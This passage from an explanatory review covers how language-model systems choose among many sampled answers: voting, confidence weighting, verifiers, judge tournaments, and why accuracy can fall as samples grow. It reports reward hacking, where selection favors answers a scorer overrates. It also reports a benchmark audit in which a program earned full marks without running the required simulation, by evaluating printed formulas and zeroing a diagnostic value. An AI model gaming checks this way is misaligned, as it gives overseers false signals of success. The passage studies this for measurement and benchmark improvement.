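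Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a vote could get wrong, those on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both with and without reasoning. For the reasoning models, this raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, because it was already about 95%.

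### Weighting votes by confidence

An ordinary vote counts a confused solution as much as a clear one. Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, tries to tell them apart using the probabilities that the model computes while writing. The confidence at each token is

−(1/k) Σ log P(j),

where P(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely next token and the sum runs over the top k. When the model strongly favors one token, the others have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large, so the score is high. One version averages this score over the last 2,048 tokens of a solution. The software keeps the most confident solutions, for example the top 10%, adds up the confidence scores behind each answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.

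The table shows part of their results with 512 samples. The weighted vote uses average confidence over the whole solution, and the last column uses confidence near the end. HMMT is another mathematics contest.

| Model and contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
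| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the correct answer would win only if its samples had an average weight a third higher than those with the common wrong answer, and confidence scores rarely differ that much. Keeping only the top 10% raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, but most of this came from DeepSeek-8B, and the other two models gained about half a point on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy to problems on which a model is confident in a wrong answer.

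Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use a similar score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. They rank the N samples by this score and give the sample at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p votes.

With p = 0 this is a plain vote, and with a very large p the most confident sample determines the result. On MATH, using 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best setting scored 64.1%, compared with 63.4% for plain voting and 56.7% for returning the single most confident sample. Confidence was therefore more useful for adjusting the vote than for replacing it.

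Results from later tests differ on how much weighting votes by confidence helps. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, high confidence in the final answer was associated with errors when reasoning was on and with correct answers when it was off. The study used eight samples, which is too few to test keeping only the top 10% by confidence.

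*Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested filtering with 160 votes per problem. Filtering added about half a point for three sets of samples and nothing for a fourth, which came from a model with more reinforcement learning and had the most similar errors. On browser tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for plain voting.

The most favorable result is in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which weights votes by how confidence changes during a solution. Its reported gains average 5.4% over plain voting and 1.7% over DeepConf's filtered version, and are clearest on harder benchmarks. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) also improved on plain voting by training a small network to recognize the confidence patterns of correct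 solutions. The training requires questions with known answers. A gain of half a point seems realistic for simple filtering on a new model, with larger gains possible on hard contests. DeepConf and similar methods need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of votes wastes computation on easy questions. Adaptive self-consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws one sample at a time and stops when the leading answer seems unlikely to be overtaken. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives the rule. If the two leading answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited samples is the share of a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution above one half. With a threshold of 95%, sampling stops after four identical answers (96.9%) or at six votes to one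 (96.5%).

*BARS* (2026) describes an even simpler rule, which stops sampling when all answers in a recent window agree. Rules like these check repeatedly, which gives a chance streak more opportunities to end sampling too soon. *CITE* (2026) offers a stricter test that limits the risk of misidentifying the most common answer, however often the software checks.

None of these rules can verify whether the most common answer is correct. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Ding's study pooled runs by students who hadn't recorded the exact model version, so the figure is approximate.

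DeepConf can also abandon a solution before it is finished. It first writes 16 complete solutions to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any new solution whose confidence falls below it. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the total weight. On four contests, the stricter setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than generating 512 full solutions, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points.

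### Voting on free-form answers

Two good essays or programs are almost never identical, so counting exact matches doesn't work for them. Universal self-consistency has the model find the consensus instead. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes software that numbers all the candidates, puts them into one prompt, and asks the model for the number of the candidate most consistent with the rest. If the reply contains no usable number, the software returns the first candidate. Long candidates have to be shortened to fit in the prompt.

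Kang and colleagues tested universal self-consistency on GSM8K, where ordinary voting is also possible. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy fell from 87.3% with 8 samples to 85.7% with 64, while that of ordinary voting rose from 89.4% to 91.0%. On programming tasks, universal self-consistency did worse than a single greedy answer with the same Llama model, but better than one with the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The method depends on the model's ability to compare many long texts, so newer models may do better.

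Another approach converts the candidates to embeddings, groups similar ones, and returns a candidate from the consensus group. AlphaCode groups programs by their outputs, which is more direct because it compares what the programs do.

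## How well can scoring models and judges pick the correct candidate?

A majority vote fails when a wrong answer appears more often than the correct one. A scorer reads the candidates themselves, so it could find a correct solution that appears only once among hundreds. How often it succeeds depends on its accuracy and on how rare the correct candidates are.

### One correct candidate among many wrong ones

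Suppose a scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 90% of the time, and a pool contains one correct candidate and m wrong ones. The software returns the correct candidate only if it outscores all the wrong ones. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of this is 0.9^m.

Assuming that comparisons are independent is too pessimistic when each candidate gets a single score, because all the comparisons then share the correct candidate's score. If that score is very high, the correct candidate beats nearly every wrong one. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, centered about 1.8 standard deviations apart, which also gives the correct candidate a 90% chance of winning a single comparison.

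| Wrong candidates | Independent comparisons | Bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 26% |

Suppose the candidates' scores are independent of one another, and a correct candidate with a given score beats a random wrong one with probability F. It then beats m wrong ones with probability F^m. The average of F^m is at least the m-th power of the average of F, so if F averages 0.9, the correct candidate beats all m wrong ones with probability at least 0.9^m.

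Having few correct candidates hurts selection more than having a large pool. If scores follow a bell curve, a single correct candidate among 10 wrong ones gets the top score 60% of the time, while with ten correct candidates and 100 wrong ones, a correct one gets the top score 88% of the time. Drawing more samples on the same problem can therefore make selection easier, as long as the very highest scores go mostly to correct candidates. Selection is hard when it takes hundreds of samples to produce just one or two correct candidates.

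### Trained scorers, and one that reads the whole pool

Some reward models score whole answers. Developers train them on solutions marked right or wrong, as Cobbe and colleagues did, or on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which can show where the reasoning goes wrong.

A good reward model doesn't always beat voting. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2, the top model on a standard test of reward models, to choose among eight candidates. Its choices beat voting with GPT-5.2 on HMMT (30.1% to 26.9%) but did worse than voting with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam (43.3% to 48.0%).

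Such models judge each candidate alone. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, that scores all the candidates together:

1. It takes the internal values that the generating model computed for the tokens of each final answer.
2. An extra network layer combines these values within each candidate, among candidates with equivalent answers, and across the whole pool.
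3. It adds the share of candidates that gave the same answer.
4. It outputs a probability that each answer is correct, after averaging the scores of equivalent answers.

The training data were 64 answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to each of 224 problems. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 64 new answers from that model. The "probe" is a small network that reads only the last token of one answer.

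| Selection method | MATH | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.6% | 39.7% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Majority vote | 73.2% | 44.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% |
| Process reward model | 73.9% | 55.2% | 46.9% | 33.9% |
| Probe | 74.3% | 52.7% | 49.0% | 33.4% |
| New verifier, one candidate at a time | 72.5% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 31.8% |
| New verifier, all 64 together | 76.1% | 58.7% | 51.0% | 35.4% |

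The last two rows show that the gain comes from seeing the other candidates. Counting votes doesn't explain it alone, because weighting the probe's scores by votes lowered its AIME accuracy to 47.9%. With only four candidates, the new verifier had no clear advantage. Despite its 7 billion parameters, the process reward model was at a disadvantage because it hadn't been trained on this model's answers. Kim and colleagues don't report coverage, so we can't tell how much of the gap their method closes.

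The new verifier scored 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, while generating them took about a minute. GenSelect, which has a language model read the candidates and choose one in writing, took about 130 seconds. Using the same small model as the judge, GenSelect scored 35.6% on AIME, about the same as voting and well below the new verifier's 46.2%.

Because scoring is fast, a variant of the verifier can check intermediate answers and stop generation once one scores high enough. On MATH, this variant matched the best accuracy of the single-candidate scorers with less than half the tokens. The method requires access to the model's internal values and training problems with known answers.

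### Checking a solution in writing, many times

A general language model can also act as a verifier by looking for mistakes in writing. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, check its own solutions:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to a problem.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searches for errors and gives a verdict of right or wrong. The average verdict is the solution's score.
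3. If the three best solutions score within 5% of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair. The solution that wins the most pairings is returned.

The table shows the number of problems solved. LiveBench is a regularly updated collection of tests, and its reasoning section consists of logic puzzles. The last column is the gain over one sample divided by the largest possible gain, which is coverage minus the single-sample result.

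| Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Written checks | Covered | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 70% |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 59% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 52% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 46% |

The AIME result comes from a single run on 15 problems. On one of those problems, a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer, because 124 of the 200 solutions gave 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 98%, while the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 76% and the most common answer scored 36%.

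On covered problems that the vote had not already solved, accuracy also rose with the number of candidates, even though the verifier had more wrong ones to reject. Zhao and colleagues call this "implicit scaling" and explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, and therefore easier to verify. This result fits the bell-curve calculation, in which ten correct candidates among 100 wrong ones do better than one correct candidate among ten wrong ones.

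Checking each of the 200 solutions 50 times, at 13,000 tokens per check, produces about 130 million tokens per question, which cost around $650. The solutions themselves take at most 1.6 million tokens, or about $8. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks lowered the total to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for checking lowered it to $12. With Flash as the checker, however, results on MATH and LiveBench Math were about the same as with a vote.

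The pairwise comparisons in step 3 also mattered. Without them, selecting by written checks solved 457 MATH problems, fewer than the vote did. The three best candidates had an average score of almost 90%, so the individual checks often failed to separate them.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that individual scores are unreliable because the model has no common scale for them. A plausible wrong solution can get a 9 out of 10 when scored alone. In their method, the model rates two solutions at a time, each from 1 to 10, and a win counts for more when the ratings are further apart. Every solution first gets a minimum number of comparisons. The remaining comparisons go to pairs with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because those pairs are the most uncertain. With 16 candidates, the method makes 16 to 48 comparisons instead of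 all 120.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this pairwise method with individual scoring. On HMMT, accuracy was 52.0% with a single sample, 63.5% with individual scoring and 73.3% with pairwise comparison. On AIME, the figures were 71.5%, 83.3% and 86.0%. The pairwise method made three times as many checks in this test, but Singh and colleagues found that it also did better when both methods used the same total number of model calls. They also had the model merge several candidates into new ones, and found that coverage fell with each round because correct solutions got lost.

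In a knockout tournament, a lone correct candidate among 128 must win seven matches. If it wins each with probability 0.9, it wins the tournament 48% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because the opponents in later rounds are the more convincing wrong solutions. If every candidate had a fixed score, a knockout would return the highest scorer, so the format helps only if comparing two solutions side by side reveals something that scoring them separately does not.

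Guan and Du use a knockout tournament in which five judges decide each match. Each judge compares the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or edge cases. It sees them in both orders, because models tend to favor one position. If a judge's two verdicts disagree, its vote is random. The solution with more votes advances. The table shows their results when GPT-5.2 generates eight candidates and GPT-5-mini judges them. In the chess task, the model must name a legal destination square for a move.

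| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Yes-or-no approval on each aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Pairs, asking five times which is better | 69.3% | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Pairs, judged by aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 70.0% |

The separate aspects and the comparisons both helped, but the aspects contributed more on the mathematics problems. The lead over yes-or-no approval on HMMT is three problems out of 93, which could be due to chance. Users can also add their own aspects. Giving extra weight to conciseness shortened the returned AIME solutions by 13% to 16% and lost at most three correct answers.

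For pools of 16 candidates, Guan and Du report how many failures had no correct candidate. From these figures, the selection rate for GPT-5.2 (how often a correct candidate was chosen when the pool contained one) was 98% on AIME, 97% on HMMT, 89% on chess moves and 55% on Humanity's Last Exam. The judges preferred the correct solution in only 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, so the high rates depend on most covered problems having several correct candidates. The Humanity's Last Exam questions are multiple-choice, so a correct answer may be a lucky guess whose reasoning looks no better than that of a wrong answer.

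The share of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage that selection closes can be calculated only for the chess task, where the single-sample score is known. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 72.3% with coverage at 81.0%, which closes about 63% of the gap. A tournament among eight candidates takes 70 judge calls (7 matches × 5 judges × 2 orders). Yes-or-no approval takes 40 calls, each with one solution instead of two. The tournament uses up to about four times as many input tokens, and it is slower because each round has to wait for the previous one.

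### Finer scores and separate criteria

Judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, a standard judge tied 27% of its comparisons. Their LLM-as-a-Verifier method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a judge gives a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2, the candidate's score is 4.8. Another candidate might get 4.6, although the judge would most likely print a 5 for both.

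In one example, an AI agent made two attempts to speed up a database query, and one failed because the agent hadn't tested it properly. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a five-point scale ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The average score on a 20-point scale ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times and lower 23 times. Breaking ties at random would have made the five-point judge right about 56 times, so the finer scores added about 21 correct rankings, a smaller gain than the number of ties suggests.

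The method also repeats each evaluation and asks separately about three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output is as expected, and whether the logs are free of errors. Each of these changes raised the share of pairs ranked correctly:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores (1 to 20 levels) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| More repetitions (1 to 16) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
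| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Repetition soon stops helping because averaging removes random variation but leaves any consistent bias.

To limit the number of comparisons, the software first compares the candidates in a ring, so that each one appears once in each position. It then takes the k best as "pivots" and compares every candidate with them. This takes at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

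comparisons for N candidates, or 74 for N = 20 and k = 3, instead of 190 for all pairs. In a test with 20 attempts per task, a random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. About 1,400 comparisons with the V1 method raised this to 64.6%, 9,630 with nine pivots reached 67.1%, and all 13,111 possible comparisons reached 67.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the first tenth of the comparisons.

On Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of three tasks out of 89. Coverage was 92.1%, so the method closed 38% of the gap between the original accuracy and coverage. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among one attempt from each of three models raised accuracy from their average of 76.1% to 78.2%. Coverage was 84.4%, so the method closed 25% of the gap. Always using the best of the three models would have given 76.8%.

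With three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison takes 24 evaluations, so comparing all ten pairs among five attempts would take 240. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 doesn't provide the token probabilities that the method needs, so Kwok and colleagues had it write an analysis, which Gemini read before scoring the attempts. These scores ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

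### Combining many weak verifiers

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 verifiers (reward models and judges). The verifiers differed so much in quality that a weighted combination beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points. Finding good weights normally takes many labeled examples, but the paper's method, Weaver, estimates them mostly from how the verifiers agree with one another.

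It first discards poor verifiers and converts the remaining scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and let verifier i accept correct candidates at rate a_i and wrong ones at rate b_i. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent once the correctness of a candidate is fixed, then

covariance of verdicts i and j = π(1 − π)(a_i − b_i)(a_j − b_j).

The left side can be measured without knowing which answers are correct, and a few labeled questions give an estimate of π. Three verifiers give three such equations, one for each pair, which are enough to find each difference a_i − b_i if the verifiers are better than chance. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate, πa_i + (1 − π)b_i, then gives a_i and b_i separately. Weaver fits such equations to all pairs at once.

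By Bayes' rule, an acceptance by verifier i multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by a_i/b_i, the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, while one with rates of 60% and 50% raises them by only a fifth. The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and verifiers that share mistakes agree often, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

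With Llama 3.3 70B writing the candidates, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, similar to the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached with one answer. The gain over a single sample averaged 14.5%. Running dozens of verifiers, some with 72 billion parameters, on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the verifiers' combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and reduced the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

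### Can a model judge better than it can generate?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between coverage and accuracy the generation-verification gap. The size of this gap doesn't show whether a model's judgment adds anything to its ability to solve problems. A more direct test is to have the same model generate and judge the answers, then compare the result with a vote, which uses only the generated answers.

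Guan and Du ran this test with eight candidates:

| Model and selection method | AIME | HMMT | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, vote | 88.0% | 37.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tournament | 90.0% | 38.7% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, vote | 53.3% | 25.8% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, tournament | 64.7% | 35.5% | 53.3% |

Judging added information in every case, though for Gemini on HMMT the gain was only one problem. The chess comparison favors the tournament over voting, because a move can have several legal destinations and the votes may split among them.

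A judge can also improve a stronger model's results. GPT-5-mini scored 64.7% on AIME when choosing among its own solutions and 82.7% when choosing among GPT-5.2's. It can't have reached the higher score just by solving the problems itself and looking for a matching answer, unless it solves many more problems as a judge than as a generator.

Older models were much worse at judging. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, from cases left over from their experiments. GPT-4o identified the correct solution 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did far better, at 84.5% and 80%. When GPT-4o was given a wrong solution alone, it identified the mistake only 31% of the time. The large gains from Gemini 1.5 Pro's written checks therefore required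 detailed instructions and thousands of checks per problem.

The advantage of judging also varies by task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, written checks closed about two-thirds of the gap between voting and coverage on puzzles about who is lying, but only a fifth on spatial puzzles. On LiveBench's olympiad questions, selecting by written checks got one fewer problem right than voting.

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics, puzzles, multiple-choice questions and programming, where answers can be checked against an answer key or a test suite. The main exception is Guan and Du's test of choosing the best chess move, in which a chess engine scored each move in pawns. GPT-5.2's moves averaged 1.98 pawns with the tournament and 1.87 with a vote. Guan and Du did not test summaries or long-form writing.

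## Why can drawing more samples make the returned answer worse?

Coverage can't fall as a model draws more samples, but the returned answer can get worse. With majority voting, more votes can make a common wrong answer more likely to win. The returned answer can also get worse when a check accepts wrong answers or a scorer rates them too highly.

### Checks that accept wrong answers

Suppose a system draws samples until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests, and returns that sample. Each sample is correct with probability p. The check accepts a correct sample with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted sample is correct is therefore

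pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Because the samples are independent, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt at a given problem is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. But an accepted answer is much less likely to be correct on a hard problem, where p is low. If the check accepts every correct sample and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is correct 95% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 51% when p = 0.05.

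Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a system with N samples returns a correct answer. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a sample passes, this probability is

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The table applies it to the problem with p = 0.05.

| Samples | Correct answer is among them | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
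| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 49% | less than 0.01% |

If returning nothing counts as a failure, extra samples never lower accuracy on the problem. But accuracy levels off at 51% while coverage approaches 100%, and the system returns a wrong answer almost as often as a correct one.

A better check raises the limit. If only 0.5% of wrong samples passed, an accepted answer would be correct 91% of the time. With a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, f is zero and the limit is 100%. In that case, rejecting some correct samples only makes the search longer. When f is above zero, rejecting correct samples also lowers the limit. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, rejecting half of the correct samples lowers it from 51% to 34%.

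Repeating an unreliable check can also lower the limit. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and accepts each wrong one 60% of the time. If half the candidates are correct (p = 0.5), an accepted answer is correct 62.5% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of the judge's verdicts would accept all the wrong answers, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Iyengar proves that repeated judging lowers the limit whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. AI judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

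### Why answers found late are less reliable

On a benchmark with easy and hard problems, the answers a system accepts late come mostly from the hard ones. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.05, with the same check as before. Then 88% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct. This falls to 64% on the fifth attempt, because the system has already accepted an answer to most of the easy problems, and to 52% on the tenth.

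This matters when returning a wrong answer is worse than returning nothing, as it can be with a program that contains a hidden bug. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and returning nothing earns 0. On this benchmark, it is best to stop after four attempts if c = 2, after two if c = 4, and not to try at all if c = 8. If c = 1, there is no reason to stop, because even on the hard problems slightly more than half of the accepted answers are correct. Adding a penalty for computation would favor stopping even earlier.

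Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They accepted programs that passed the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, then ran them on the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They had at least 200 samples per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but also converted them to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

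Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often faulty. For some of these models, the faulty share was so large that no number of attempts would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a faulty program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and it fell to zero when the penalty was high enough.

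They also describe a simple model of the process in which tasks are either easy or hard. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a single rejection raises the probability that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. The chance that an accepted program is correct then falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second.

### How far does the finding extend?

The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are short Python functions. The best number of attempts also varied between models. The share of faulty programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so with those models it was worth making many more attempts when errors did little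 harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Iyengar reports a replication on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the contest problems of CodeContests, but defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong programs that pass (f in the formula). This rate rises as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues' main result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For example, about 10% of accepted programs are wrong for a weak model with p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, compared with about 2% for a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

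Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier accepted one, and had human reviewers re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The reviewers judged 28% to be false positives when the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Some of these solutions may have had the right answer but unsound reasoning, so the share with wrong answers may be lower.

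More recent test suites also have gaps. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a suite for coding agents that found 28 defects in the checks. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In one of those two cases, a 134-line program received full marks on a fluid-dynamics task without running a simulation. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and set one of the diagnostic values to zero. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of an incorrect contest program that passed all the benchmark's tests, and proposes having an AI agent search for inputs that expose such programs. Better tests therefore raise the limit, but they may not remove it.

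### When the highest score goes to a wrong answer

The accuracy of best-of-n can fall as n grows, not just level off. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and get a score of 0.8. Another 69% are wrong and get 0.5. The remaining 1% are also wrong but get 1, because they contain something that the scorer overrates. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the n samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.69^n.

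| Samples | Correct answer is among them | Returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | less than 0.01% |

This scorer scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test of reward models. But picking the highest-scoring answer from many candidates also favors answers that the scorer overrates. Researchers call the resulting decline in answer quality over-optimization or reward hacking.

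In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's accuracy on school mathematics eventually began to fall as they increased the number of candidate solutions. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a more general 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that optimizing a stand-in for the true goal can raise the predicted reward while making the actual results worse.

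The decline doesn't require a distinct group of overrated answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider scores that follow two bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. The highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

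n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this gives about 260 samples. With 1.2 instead of 1.3, it gives about 270,000, so a small error in estimating the spread can change the result by a factor of about 1,000.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score Brown and colleagues' samples, which had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of samples grew.

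They also designed a rule for stopping early. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one belongs to the correct answers, and stops if the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to over-optimization, this improved accuracy where best-of-n had been declining. The rule can't help if the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average, because it would then treat the wrong answers as correct.

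### How common is the decline?

Gui and colleagues found it to be rare. Let Q(u) be the share of correct answers among those at rank u, where u = 0 is the lowest score on a problem and u = 1 the highest. The best of n random ranks has density n·u^(n−1), so the accuracy of best-of-n is

∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Drawing more samples can lower accuracy only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. For large n, accuracy depends mostly on Q at the very top of the score distribution. With 64 samples, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of that distribution nearly half the time.

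The tests covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. With four of these six models, drawing more samples clearly reduced accuracy. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With the other three, every increase beyond one sample lowered accuracy, and the total loss at 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

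Pool size may explain part of the difference from Yano and colleagues' results. If a scorer overrates one answer in a thousand, only about 3% of pools of 32 contain such an answer, but almost every pool of 10,000 does. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

Whether drawing more samples helps or hurts also depends on the scorer. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, compared two small reward models on GSM8K. With the older one, OASST, choosing among 256 answers instead of taking one raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 4.2 points but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.5 and Qwen3.5-4B's by 1.5. With the newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, it raised Gemma's accuracy by 23.7 points and Llama's by 15.9, and did not lower Qwen's. OASST was accurate enough to help the weakest model,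 but not to improve on answers that were already mostly right.

### Is best-of-n the best way to use a flawed score?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how good the returned answer can be when the score is imperfect. They measure the scorer by ε, its root-mean-square error on the model's own answers. They also use the word "coverage" for something other than the share of problems with a correct sample. Their version compares the model π with a better model π*:

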